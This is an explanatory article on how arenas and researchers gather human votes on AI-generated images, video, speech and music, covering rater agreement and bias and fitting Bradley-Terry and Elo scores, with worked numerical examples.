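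Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* uses one female and one male voice per model, choosing those that the provider's documentation describes as most conversational. The wording of that documentation can therefore affect which voices are tested. The benchmark also mixes recordings of real people into the comparisons to measure how often listeners choose a model over a human.

Songs are longer, and few people will listen to two of them in full. Artificial Analysis generates one track of about three minutes per prompt and requires voters to listen to at least ten seconds of each, so a song that starts well but gets much worse later could still win many votes. The company sets all tracks to a similar loudness without compressing the difference between quiet and loud passages, and removes embedded artwork and other data that might identify the maker.

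*Music Arena* has a more elaborate procedure because its visitors may ask for anything. A language model first rejects prompts that refer to copyrighted music or artists, then works out whether the visitor wants vocals and how long the piece should be. For instance, "Folk song about a cat named Chamomile" implies lyrics. The site then picks two models that can meet the request. Some models can generate vocals but not lyrics, so another language model writes the lyrics for them, and a music model may lose votes because of dull lyrics it didn't write.

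The site holds back the faster model's track until both are ready and hides the tracks' lengths. Visitors can vote once they have listened to four seconds of each track, choosing A, B, tie or both bad. The site then reveals the models' names and speeds. As a reward for choosing A or B, visitors can download the track they preferred. They can also add comments, and the site records when they pressed play and pause.

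One published record, for a Celtic punk song about the arena itself, shows that hiding a track's length on screen doesn't help once the track has ended. ACE-Step finished generating about 25 seconds before its rival, Riffusion's FUZZ 1.0, so holding its track back was useful. But the ACE-Step track lasted 30 seconds and the other more than three minutes. The listener heard all of the short track and about 49 seconds of the long one, voted for the long one and commented that the loser was "lower quality and shorter".

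### Asking the question

The wording of the question also influences the vote. Rapidata, which collects human ratings, has asked raters separately which image looks better overall, which has fewer strange details and which follows the prompt more closely. A beautiful picture of the wrong subject could win on overall looks but lose on following the prompt. For speech, Deccan AI asks which clip sounds more natural, while Design Arena asks which sounds more human. A clip that sounds like a polished newsreader might do better on Deccan AI's question than on Design Arena's, especially since Design Arena's scripts keep the hesitations and false starts of real conversation.

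Artificial Analysis adds short hints to each image or video comparison, based on the prompt's use case, style and main capability. Someone judging a poster might be told to check the small print. Hints help raters notice requirements they would otherwise overlook. They also lead raters to give the hinted quality more weight than they would unprompted, so the ranking partly reflects the company's idea of what matters in each prompt.

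Sites differ more in the answers they allow:

| Ranking | Minimum before voting | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, video | 8 seconds of each clip | A or B |
| Artificial Analysis, music | 10 seconds of each track | A or B |
| *Music Arena* | 4 seconds of each track | A, B, tie, both bad |
| Deccan AI, speech | both clips in full | A, B, both natural, neither natural |

Forcing raters to choose keeps every vote usable but records guesses as preferences. A tie button separates out the guesses but leaves fewer usable votes. For *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic music scoring, researchers started with 2,800 records from Music Arena and had 1,340 left after removing failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes. They discarded the ties because people differ in how similar two tracks must be before they call them equal. Deccan AI instead keeps ties and gives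 each model half a win, as GenAI-Arena does.

A tie can also hide a shared failure. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, uses blind comparisons with a tie option for speech quality and overall fit to the prompt. For written text in the picture, raters instead score each video alone as good, OK or poor, because two videos full of gibberish might tie. The "both bad" button is a cruder way to handle the same problem. In *AVGen-Bench*'s speech comparisons, raters also see the exact lines the characters must say, which makes a missing word easier to catch.

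Hiding the models' names until after the vote is harder when several people judge the same pair. When Arena collected video votes on Discord, it showed the names after two votes but let anyone keep voting. It counted only the votes cast before the names appeared.

### Open visitors or a screened panel

When Arena brought its video comparisons from Discord to its website, it argued that broader access would bring more kinds of prompts, languages and uses, making the ranking more representative of real use. But an open site still attracts some groups more than others, and *Music Arena*'s designers expect their users to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI.

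TTS Arena's *Voting* describes how the site lets the public judge synthetic speech without using the public's prompts in its ratings. Anyone with an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, can vote. A vote counts only if the visitor used an unchanged line from the site's own pool, and only the first time that line is used. Visitors can also type their own lines and listen to the results, but this doesn't affect the ratings.

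Artificial Analysis based its first image scores, in 2024, on votes from its Image Arena, where the public could take part. It now excludes public votes from its image, video and music rankings. For speech, a paid panel supplies most of the ratings. Panelists for English must be native speakers living in the US or UK, and those for other languages must be native speakers of the language.

Artificial Analysis keeps screening raters after they join. About one in five video comparisons in each session is a planted check, a pair on which earlier raters strongly agreed. If a rater fails, Artificial Analysis discards every vote from that session. It never counts votes on the checks themselves. *Event-Driven Video Generation* planted checks in 10% of assignments, such as a video that plainly didn't match its prompt. It also repeated some pairs with the sides swapped to catch raters who always pick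 the same side. It accepted only crowd workers with at least 500 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate.

If one in five comparisons in a session of 20 is a check, a person clicking at random would pass all four checks only 6% of the time, against 25% with two checks. Four checks take up a fifth of the raters' time, and they can also catch honest people. If 90% of attentive raters choose the consensus answer on each check, about a third of them would miss at least one of the four. A publisher therefore has to use very easy pairs or allow a mistake, and neither policy removes a careful rater who can't tell good typography from bad. Strict checks on less obvious pairs would remove people for having unusual taste.

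Moving to a panel seems clearly worthwhile for speech, particularly in languages such as Vietnamese or Arabic, where few visitors to an English-language site could judge the accent. It probably also helps with music and with video that has sound, because many visitors wouldn't put on headphones or sit through both clips. The case is weaker for images, which take seconds to judge. A panel also loses the advantage of having visitors vote on their own requests. Paid raters work from a hint about what to look for and have some reason to finish quickly.

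Artificial Analysis compares the paid and public rankings for speech as a consistency check. A published comparison of this kind for images would help show how much is lost by using a paid panel instead of the public. If the public preferred brighter and more dramatic pictures than the panel did, for example, a company making advertisements for that public would have good reason to use the public's ranking.

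## How far raters agree and what sways them

Careful raters can still pick different winners. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) showed 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, and some of it is always luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for the luck:

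κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if raters answered at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When raters use two answers equally often, Pₑ is 0.5, so the designers' 62.4% agreement gives a kappa of (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.248. Cohen's kappa makes the same correction for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing answers and numerical scales, and for the designers it was 0.248 as well.

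A tie button lowers chance agreement, Pₑ. If raters choose A and B 40% of the time each and call the rest ties, Pₑ is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. But raters also have to agree on when two outputs are close enough to be a tie.

Researchers often give each pair to three raters and report how many votes were unanimous. That figure makes agreement look worse than it is, because three raters choosing at random would be unanimous only 25% of the time, and a 2–1 split still contains one agreeing pair of raters out of three. *SpeechCritic* (2026) had raters compare two dubbed versions of an English recording. They were unanimous on 59% of the Japanese pairs and 47% of the Spanish pairs, which means that two raters agreed 73% and 65% of the time on average.

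Two image studies also used three raters. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), they compared image generators with and without an extra stage of training. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), they compared pictures made from language models' written ideas. In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three computer vision researchers judge video clips made of several shots.

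| Study | Material | Raters and pairs | Agreement between two raters | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* | images | 3 raters, 160 pairs | 82% | 0.69 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | images | 3 raters, 400 pairs | 84%, ties excluded | 0.49 |
| Peng and colleagues | phone screens | 20 raters, 600 pairs | 62% | 0.25 |
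| Huang and colleagues | video | 3 raters, 30 pairs | 77%, ties excluded | 0.36 |
| *SpeechCritic*, Japanese | speech | 3 raters, 578 pairs | 73% | about 0.45 |
| *SpeechCritic*, Spanish | speech | 3 raters, 584 pairs | 65% | about 0.29 |

The speech kappas assume that both options won equally often. Much of the spread in the table probably comes from differences in the outputs being compared. In the second image study, each rater favoured the model with extra training on every set of prompts, so many pairs must have had a fairly clear winner. The video kappa comes from only 30 pairs and could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

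Raters agree less on numerical scores for audio. *GSRM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between two listeners' scores for how human a conversation sounded. The researchers call this correlation strong and treat it as a ceiling for automatic scores, but one listener's scores account for only about 28% of the variation in the other's.

Low agreement doesn't make a ranking wrong. Suppose that on every prompt 60% of people prefer model A to model B. Two raters will agree just 52% of the time, and kappa will be close to 0. If instead everybody prefers A on 60% of prompts and B on the other 40%, kappa is 1. Model A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points in both cases, so a reader can't tell from its score which one produced it.

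### Why raters disagree

One cause of disagreement is carelessness. If some raters click at random, the model that careful raters prefer still comes out ahead once there are enough votes, but its measured lead stays too small. Random votes on unusable prompts shrink the lead in the same way.

Raters also disagree when two outputs are nearly tied. Two watercolours of a harbour may be so alike that a rater would choose differently on another day. More votes bring the result closer to 50%, which is the right answer for such a pair.

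The third cause is taste. Say 60% of people like saturated colours and 40% like muted ones, and the two models differ only in saturation. A million votes would measure the 60% very precisely, but the model with muted colours would still be better for the other 40%.

An even split on a single pair could come from any of these causes. Showing the pair to the same people again helps to tell the causes apart. People with firm tastes repeat their choice, people facing a near-tie often switch, and careless raters switch even when one output is plainly broken.

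In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns without repeating pairs. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four image models. For each prompt, a designer judged all six possible pairs, which gave a ranking of the four outputs. The researchers measured how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were, and whether majorities formed a cycle, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Groups with conflicting tastes can produce cycles even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

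On each of nine criteria, the designers' rankings differed from random ones on at least two of these three measures. The designers shared some standards but not many, agreeing about as much as people ranking sushi or films and less than raters of photo-style images. Their rankings showed roughly twice as much common signal for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony. One designer's choices matched the rest about 74% of the time.

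The lower agreement among experts than among crowds may be due to the images rather than the raters, since the photo-style images came from different models and prompts. A misshapen hand in a photograph is an obvious flaw, while two competent posters may differ only in style.

The clearest evidence that raters' choices reflect personal taste rather than random clicking comes from Peng and colleagues. They trained a model on 360 judgments from one designer, and it predicted that designer's other choices better than the same model trained on all 7,200 judgments from 20 designers.

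They also asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options and others a dense one with everything in view. Some found light themes trustworthy, while others thought dark themes looked more premium. The designers also differed over decorative pictures and over whether one button should dominate the screen. Agreement also varied with the type of screen, reaching 72% on forms but only 54% to 57% on login flows, camera screens and media players.

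The designers could also mark a choice as "much better", which in principle records the strength of preference that a plain vote omits. One designer used the strong options for 0.17% of pairs and another for 93.67%, so asking about strength brings back the personal rating scales that pairwise comparison was meant to avoid. Agreement on the four-way answers was 38.6%, with an alpha of 0.10.

### Attractive faces

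Some influences push most raters in the same direction and can therefore shift a ranking while agreement stays high. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether an attractive face makes people rate a picture as better.

Researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or withdrew consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. They were told that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

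The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated images couldn't explain the result. For each participant, the researchers averaged the difference in attractiveness between the photograph ranked higher and the one ranked lower. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether such differences lean to one side, gave p-values of 0.0018 for the fidelity wording and 0.0006 for the aesthetic wording. If attractiveness had no bearing on the rankings, differences at least this lopsided would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 studies.

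Attractiveness mattered more under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028, Mann–Whitney U test between the two groups of participants). Faces that looked trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect. People who took longer over the survey showed less of the bias, but the trend wasn't significant.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers turned the rankings into simulated matches between a group of real photographs and a group of AI-generated faces. They updated both groups' scores with online Elo and repeated the process 10,000 times in random order. The AI faces were much more attractive in one set-up (an average rating of 67.9 against 34.1), and the photographs were somewhat more attractive in the other (63.5 against 53.7).

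| Instruction | Much more attractive AI faces | Somewhat more attractive photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity or quality | AI ahead by 117 points | AI ahead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | AI ahead by 131 | photographs ahead by 24 |
| Both groups together | AI ahead by 124 | photographs ahead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to a win rate of 67%. The paper gives a standard error of 0.6 points for these scores, but that reflects only the random order of the simulated matches. The uncertainty from having just 47 participants is much larger.

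The simulation has other weaknesses, several of which Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have raised the later rating. They ranked four faces at a time, without prompts, whereas an arena visitor compares two answers to a request. The researchers also chose the match-ups to show a vulnerability and don't claim to have measured the distortion on any existing leaderboard.

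They also assume that a real photograph is at least as good a picture as a generated one. None of the photographs was labeled "blurry", and in 87 of 100 sets an automatic detector rated the AI images more likely to be fake. Still, a straight line through the two combined results would put the AI faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. The participants may not have found the photographs better.

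The effect on a general ranking would be much smaller than 124 points. If one comparison in ten depended on a face and the models were otherwise equal, a 67% win rate on those comparisons would give an overall win rate of 51.7%, or a lead of 12 points, which is enough to change the order of closely ranked models. The effect could be much larger in a portrait category.

The bias also appears in reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score images automatically. The researchers edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs and scored the resulting 16,000 images. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models tested: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The editing tool may have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3 scores also correlated with attractiveness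 on unedited photographs, at 0.35.

ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30. The raters behind its training data had to rank images by fidelity, harmlessness and match to the text, while PickScore's raters read "Click the image you personally prefer." This fits the finding on wording, although the two reward models also differ in other ways.

When the researchers used HPSv2.1 to steer the image generator PixArt-α with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness of the results rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers had used human preferences to train at least 10 of the 18 open models on Arena's text-to-image list in August 2026. Training on votes may therefore lead models to draw the kinds of faces that raters prefer.

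### What crowd workers rewarded

*MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger crowd of 700 to 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared generated images, videos and sounds on 200 tasks of each kind. Each task had a request followed by an instruction to edit the result.

Realism and following the instructions strongly influenced image ratings. DALL·E 3 HD made high-quality pictures but ranked lower because they looked less real. For video, workers preferred clips that were realistic, smooth and faithful to the prompt, and they rated clips with distorted faces much lower. Length had little effect on ratings. Show-1 made longer videos than its rivals but did badly because its faces were distorted.

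The researchers offered these explanations for a ranking but didn't test them by varying realism and length separately. The point about length is based largely on Show-1, whose longer clips also had worse faces. In audio, the tasks were too hard for most models. AudioLDM2 came first even though it didn't produce high-quality sound or follow instructions well, so raters were mostly choosing between poor outputs.

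### Position, length and language

An option's position on the screen can also sway raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetics both by choosing between two options and by rating each from 1 to 5. Option A's win rate ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across raters. That looks like a habit of choosing the first option, but A could instead have been the better option more often.

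If one rater in five always picks the left-hand output, a model that is always on the left wins 60% of the votes against an equal rival, a false lead of 70 Elo points. With random placement, those raters' votes favor neither model on average. Huang and colleagues kept each system on the left in 49% to 51% of its pairs. The order of tasks can also bias ratings as people tire or learn. *TTSDS2* (2025), a listening test with 200 native English speakers, varied the order of its three parts from person to person.

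Length is easy to control. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), raters heard ten seconds of every track, so a longer song could not give a model an advantage.

The effect of language or culture is harder to isolate. Raters agreed less on Spanish dubbing than on Japanese, but the difference could come from the languages, the raters or the systems that produced the speech. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners in three countries rated how well music evoked tastes such as bitterness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19 in Argentina, 0.17 in Japan and 0.10 in Italy, where listeners gave the "bitter" music almost the same rating on all four tastes. These ratings don't record which track people liked, but they suggest that a panel from one country may hear differences that another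 panel doesn't.

### Instructions and training

Better instructions can help raters agree more. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation. Researchers had trained the raters they recruited themselves in only eight of the papers, and had checked how far those raters agreed in only two.

They then ran their own test with 2,000 pairs of clips from five video models. Five raters from each of three groups judged every pair on six criteria. One group was experienced Mechanical Turk workers, and the other two were volunteers recruited by the laboratory, one trained and one untrained. The trained volunteers learned two or three things to look for under each criterion, with worked examples. For motion quality, for example, they learned to consider whether movement was fluid, whether it obeyed physical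 laws and whether there was enough of it.

On a pilot set of 200 pairs, Krippendorff's alpha changed as follows:

| Criterion | Untrained volunteers and paid workers | Trained volunteers and paid workers | Paid workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Motion quality | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Match to the text | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Ethical robustness | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
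| Overall preference | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Training also changed the ranking. On overall preference, untrained volunteers ranked Videocrafter2 third and Latte fifth. Trained volunteers swapped the two, matching the paid workers' order. All three groups ranked Gen2 first and Pika second, so training changed the order only of models that were close together.

However, the paid workers had received the same training. Their agreement with the trained volunteers could mean that both groups had become better judges, or only that both had learned the same definitions. Learning the definitions may be the same as becoming a better judge of video quality, but this is less clear for overall preference, because the instructions told raters to consider originality and emotional value, which a viewer at home might not care about. Zhang and colleagues warn that trained volunteers keep some biases, including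 a preference for new models, and that a crowd's varied backgrounds make it a better guide to subjective criteria.

### Which influences to remove

Raters agree most when they can check the answer. Huang and colleagues had five raters score videos from 1 to 5 and measured the reliability of the average score, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.97 for whether the video used the requested transitions between shots and 0.68 for aesthetic quality. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), one picture in each pair matched the prompt and the other showed a more stereotypical scene. Average kappa between raters was 0.68, although one pair of raters reached only 0.41. Raters disagree somewhat even when a question has a right answer, and clearer instructions might well reduce this.

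Training raters can produce similar agreement on qualities that have no right answer. The five professionals in *Reward Lightning* (2026) rated batches of 200 video pairs, discussed their conflicts and repeated this until agreement stopped rising. Their final kappa was 0.68 for ratings of motion, visual quality and match to the prompt. Such a team can give a developer consistent labels, but the labels reflect a standard that five people negotiated, and other viewers may not share it.

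Statistical controls can reduce an influence after raters have voted. Mannering and colleagues adjusted reward model scores to depend as little as possible on predicted attractiveness. For one image model, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09, with only small changes to the scores. The method only works for influences that someone has identified and measured, and the attractiveness predictor has its own biases.

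Someone also has to decide whether the influence belongs in the score. The researchers propose that attractiveness should count only when the prompt asks for it. That seems right for a ranking meant to measure image quality or how well images follow the prompt, since someone who wants an ordinary-looking face should be able to get one. But raters' preference for attractive faces is probably useful to a company choosing a model to make cosmetics advertisements. Position and loudness are easier cases, because hardly anyone would argue that either should affect a model's score.

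Taste is harder to handle because correcting for it would mean deciding whose taste is wrong. Publishers could report separate scores for groups of raters who tend to agree, but that takes many votes per person. Each personal model in the designers' study learned from 360 judgments, while the average Chatbot Arena user had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024.

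## From votes to Bradley-Terry scores

The raters' votes give a table of how often each model beat each of the others. The simplest summary is each model's overall win rate, but that depends on which opponents it faced. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against the five best rivals is stronger than one that wins 60% against the five worst. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by estimating all the models' strengths together.

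### The model and its likelihood

If θᵢ is the strength of system i, its chance of beating system j is

p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The publisher can't observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them from the votes. Let w(i,j) be the number of votes in which i beat j. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record is proportional to the product of p(i beats j)^w(i,j) over every ordered pair, called the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that maximize this product.

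Calculus turns that search into a simple condition. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood and setting its slope to zero gives one equation per model:

actual wins of i = sum over opponents j of n(i,j) × p(i beats j)

Here n(i,j) is the number of votes on the pair. At the best fit, each model's total wins predicted from the strengths equal its actual total wins. The predicted and actual wins on individual pairs can still differ, which matters when the Bradley-Terry model fits badly.

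Chiang and colleagues describe the same calculation as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for one model in the pair, a −1 for the other and a 0 for every other model. Any statistics package can therefore produce a leaderboard.

### Three models by hand

Suppose raters cast 100 votes on each pair among models A, B and C. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30, and A beats C 75–25. That gives A 135 wins, B 110 and C 55.

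It helps to write πᵢ for e^θᵢ, because the chance that A beats B is then π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Rearranging the condition on wins gives a rule for improving a guess:

new πᵢ = (wins of i) / (sum over j of n(i,j) / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

Every π starts at 1. Each of A's two opponents contributes 100/2 = 50 to the denominator, so A's new value is 135/100 = 1.35. B moves to 1.10 and C to 0.55. In the second round, A's denominator is 100/(1.35 + 1.10) + 100/(1.35 + 0.55), or 93.4, and its value rises to 135/93.4 = 1.445. The gaps below are in Elo points.

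| Round | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.350 | 1.100 | 0.550 | 36 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.445 | 1.085 | 0.486 | 50 | 140 |
| 3 | 1.478 | 1.066 | 0.476 | 57 | 140 |
| 4 | 1.492 | 1.056 | 0.474 | 60 | 139 |
| Final fit | | | | 62.7 | 138.3 |

After about seven rounds the gaps are within half a point of their final values. The fit is a compromise, because the three head-to-head results don't quite agree with each other:

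| Pair | Recorded win rate | Gap from that pair alone | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 70.4 | 62.7 | 58.9% |
| B over C | 70% | 147.2 | 138.3 | 68.9% |
| A over C | 75% | 190.8 | 201.0 | 76.1% |

Calculated separately, the gaps from the first two results add up to a 217.6-point lead for A over C, but the direct comparison gives a lead of only 190.8. One strength per model can't reproduce both, so the fit narrows the first two gaps and widens the third. Each model's predicted total wins still match its actual total. For A, the predicted wins are 58.9 + 76.1 = 135.

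When raters judge every pair equally often, as here, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models in order of total wins. The fit changes that order only when some models have faced harder opponents than others.

*Video2World* (2026), a test of AI agents that turn videos into interactive scenes, had three raters judge each pair of outputs. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all 243 individual judgments rather than the 81 majority verdicts. This is the better choice because taking majorities exaggerates the gaps between agents' scores. If each rater independently prefers A 60% of the time, the majority of three prefers A 64.8% of the time, and a 70-point lead becomes a 106-point lead.

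### Elo points and the anchor

The strengths above use powers of e, and the Elo scale uses powers of 10 with 400 points to each factor of ten in the odds. One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10 = 173.7 points:

score of i = 1000 + 173.7 × (θᵢ − θ(anchor))

With B as the anchor at 1000, A scores 1063 and C scores 862.

Publishers fix the reference point in different ways. Chiang and colleagues set one strength at zero. *Video2World* sets the average at 1000, which on the example would give A 1088, B 1025 and C 887. The gaps are the same, but setting the average makes each score depend on which models are listed. If a newcomer 200 points above B joined the list, A's score would fall from 1088 to 1032 even if raters judged A no differently. With B fixed at 1000, A's score would stay at 1063.

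The factor of 173.7 is easy to get wrong. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) describe Chatbot Arena's usual practice as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, and call this purely cosmetic. The rule gives Elo points only if the fit used powers of 10. If the strengths are on the natural scale, it makes every gap 2.3 times too large, and the Elo formula then predicts far too many wins for the higher-rated model.

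### Ties and strong preferences

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win for each side or, like *VibeVideoBench*, leave it out of the fit.

The treatment changes the gaps, and a model with its own parameter for ties shows by how much. In the version that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

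i wins : j wins : tie = πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and ties become rarer as the models' strengths move apart. If evenly matched models tie 20% of the time, ν is 0.5, and a model with a 200-point lead wins 62.6% of comparisons, loses 19.8% and ties 17.6%. Dropping the ties leaves a 76% win rate, which recovers the 200 points. Counting each tie as half a win gives 71.4%, which implies a lead of only 159 points. This shrinks gaps in the same way as coin flips on unusable prompts do, so two sites with identical raters could report different leads if they treat ties differently.

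In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a different model, in which a rater calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested both approaches on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties. A single tie parameter for all 129 chatbots fitted the ties badly, since some pairs tie far more often than the gap between their scores would suggest. Letting the parameter vary by pair greatly reduced the error on the votes used for fitting. On held-out votes, a moderately flexible version halved the Rao-Kupper model's error on ties, while the most flexible version did about as badly as the single parameter.

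All this had little effect on the rankings. Across 30 variants of the model, Kendall's tau between any two rankings was at least 0.96, so they put at least about 98% of pairs of chatbots in the same order. The top places were stable, and most changes were lower down.

Some researchers also weight votes by how strongly the rater felt. *StayStill* (2026), a study of animated characters that stand idle, gives a tie a weight of 1, a slight preference 2 and a clear preference 4. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 clearly prefer B, A gets 120 and B gets 160, so B leads by 50 points although most raters chose A. That may be the right answer if the 40 cared more. But the weight of 4 is a convention, and raters differ a lot in how readily they call a preference clear.

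### Unbeaten models

If a model has won every comparison, its estimated strength is infinite, because a higher strength always makes that record more probable. This can happen to a strong new model in its first hours on a leaderboard. Similarly, a model that has lost every comparison has an estimate of minus infinity.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme strengths. Angelopoulos and colleagues subtract a multiple of the strengths' size from the quantity they maximise. The effect is much like adding imaginary votes. Suppose a new model has beaten a 1000-point model 20 times out of 20. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss makes the odds 21 to 1, for a score of 1529. Adding half a vote each way makes them 41 to 1, for a score of 1645. The choice of penalty changes the score by 116 points here, but it stops mattering once the model has a few hundred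 votes and some real losses.

Regularisation can also hide a more serious problem. If a site never compares its older models with its newer ones, the votes contain no information about the gap between the two groups. Without a penalty, the fit then has no unique solution, which alerts the publisher to the problem, but with a penalty the software still returns a ranking of all the models.

### Uneven pairings

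Publishers rarely collect the same number of votes on each pair, since they favour close matches and new models. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the uneven counts would affect only the precision of the scores. Because the model is an approximation, they also shift the scores toward values that best fit the pairs with the most votes.

In the three-model example, suppose A and C met 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 75%. The fitted gap between them shrinks from 201 to 192 points, close to the 191 implied by their direct results. A's score falls from 1063 to 1059 and C's rises from 862 to 866. The shifts are small because the three results already nearly agreed.

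Chiang and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing each vote by the probability that the site would draw that pair. Each A–C vote would then count a tenth as much, and the scores would return to 1063 and 862. LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind all its leaderboards, lists a similar reweighting among recent changes, meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Reweighting adds noise, because a pair that the site draws a tenth as often gets ten times the weight per vote, so a few odd votes on a rare pair can move a score noticeably.

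### Terms for style

The same regression can hold more than one number per model. LMArena uses an extension of this kind for its style-controlled leaderboards, which aim to separate the substance of a chatbot's answer from features such as its length and formatting. The model becomes

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(A) − θ(B) + β × (z(A) − z(B)))))

where z measures the feature in each output and β is its effect, which the fit estimates along with the strengths. For images, z could be brightness or the attractiveness of a face. A constant added in the same place would capture any habit of picking the left-hand output.

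The method works only if the feature varies within a model's own outputs. If some video models always produce sound and others never do, the effect of sound can't be separated from the models' strengths, because any advantage from sound could equally be extra quality in every model that has it. Regularisation would still produce separate estimates, but the split between them would be meaningless. Answer length is easier to handle because every chatbot gives both short and long answers.

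Angelopoulos and colleagues give separate strengths to the parts of a system, and have used this to rank AI agents' models, tools and frameworks jointly. Image and video leaderboards could score a generator separately from the service that rewrites its prompts, if they ran several generators both with and without the rewriter.

### Updating one vote at a time

Online Elo never looks at the whole table. It starts every model at the same rating and adjusts two ratings after each vote:

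new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the win chance that the current ratings predict, and K is the step size. With K at 32, if two models start at 1000 and one wins the first vote, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. The rule is easy to program, and papers on image and video generation still use it, with different step sizes. *FOCUS* (2025), a method for drawing several subjects in one picture, uses a K of 32. *PICABench* (2025), a test of physically realistic image editing, uses 24 and doesn't let any rating fall below 700.

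Online Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes and the step size, K. Suppose A beats B in the first 60 votes and loses the next 40. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 70 points ahead whatever the order. Online Elo with a K of 32 puts A about 400 points behind, because the later losses largely outweigh the early wins. With a K of 1, A finishes 11 points ahead, because 100 small steps barely move the ratings from their starting values.

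Researchers often deal with the first problem by shuffling the votes many times and averaging the results. *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023), the technical paper for an early open video generator, used a K of 1 and averaged 1,000 runs in random order. This removes the effect of vote order but leaves the ratings too close to the starting value. In the example above, the average lead over shuffled runs would be about 17 points instead of 70. The paper compared four versions of the model on 64 prompts with about three votes per pair, so each version took part in roughly 576 votes on each quality. If the versions were fairly evenly matched, the gaps between their ratings would be around two-thirds of their Bradley-Terry size. The ranking of the versions was probably unaffected, but a reader who converted the points into win rates would underestimate the differences.

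A large K has the opposite fault of keeping ratings from settling. At a K of 32, the gap between two equally good models that keep meeting wanders around zero, typically by about 75 points in either direction, no matter how many votes come in. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran online Elo twice on the same data, with a K of 25 and 10,000 shuffles each time, and the two runs still put one pair of models in different orders.

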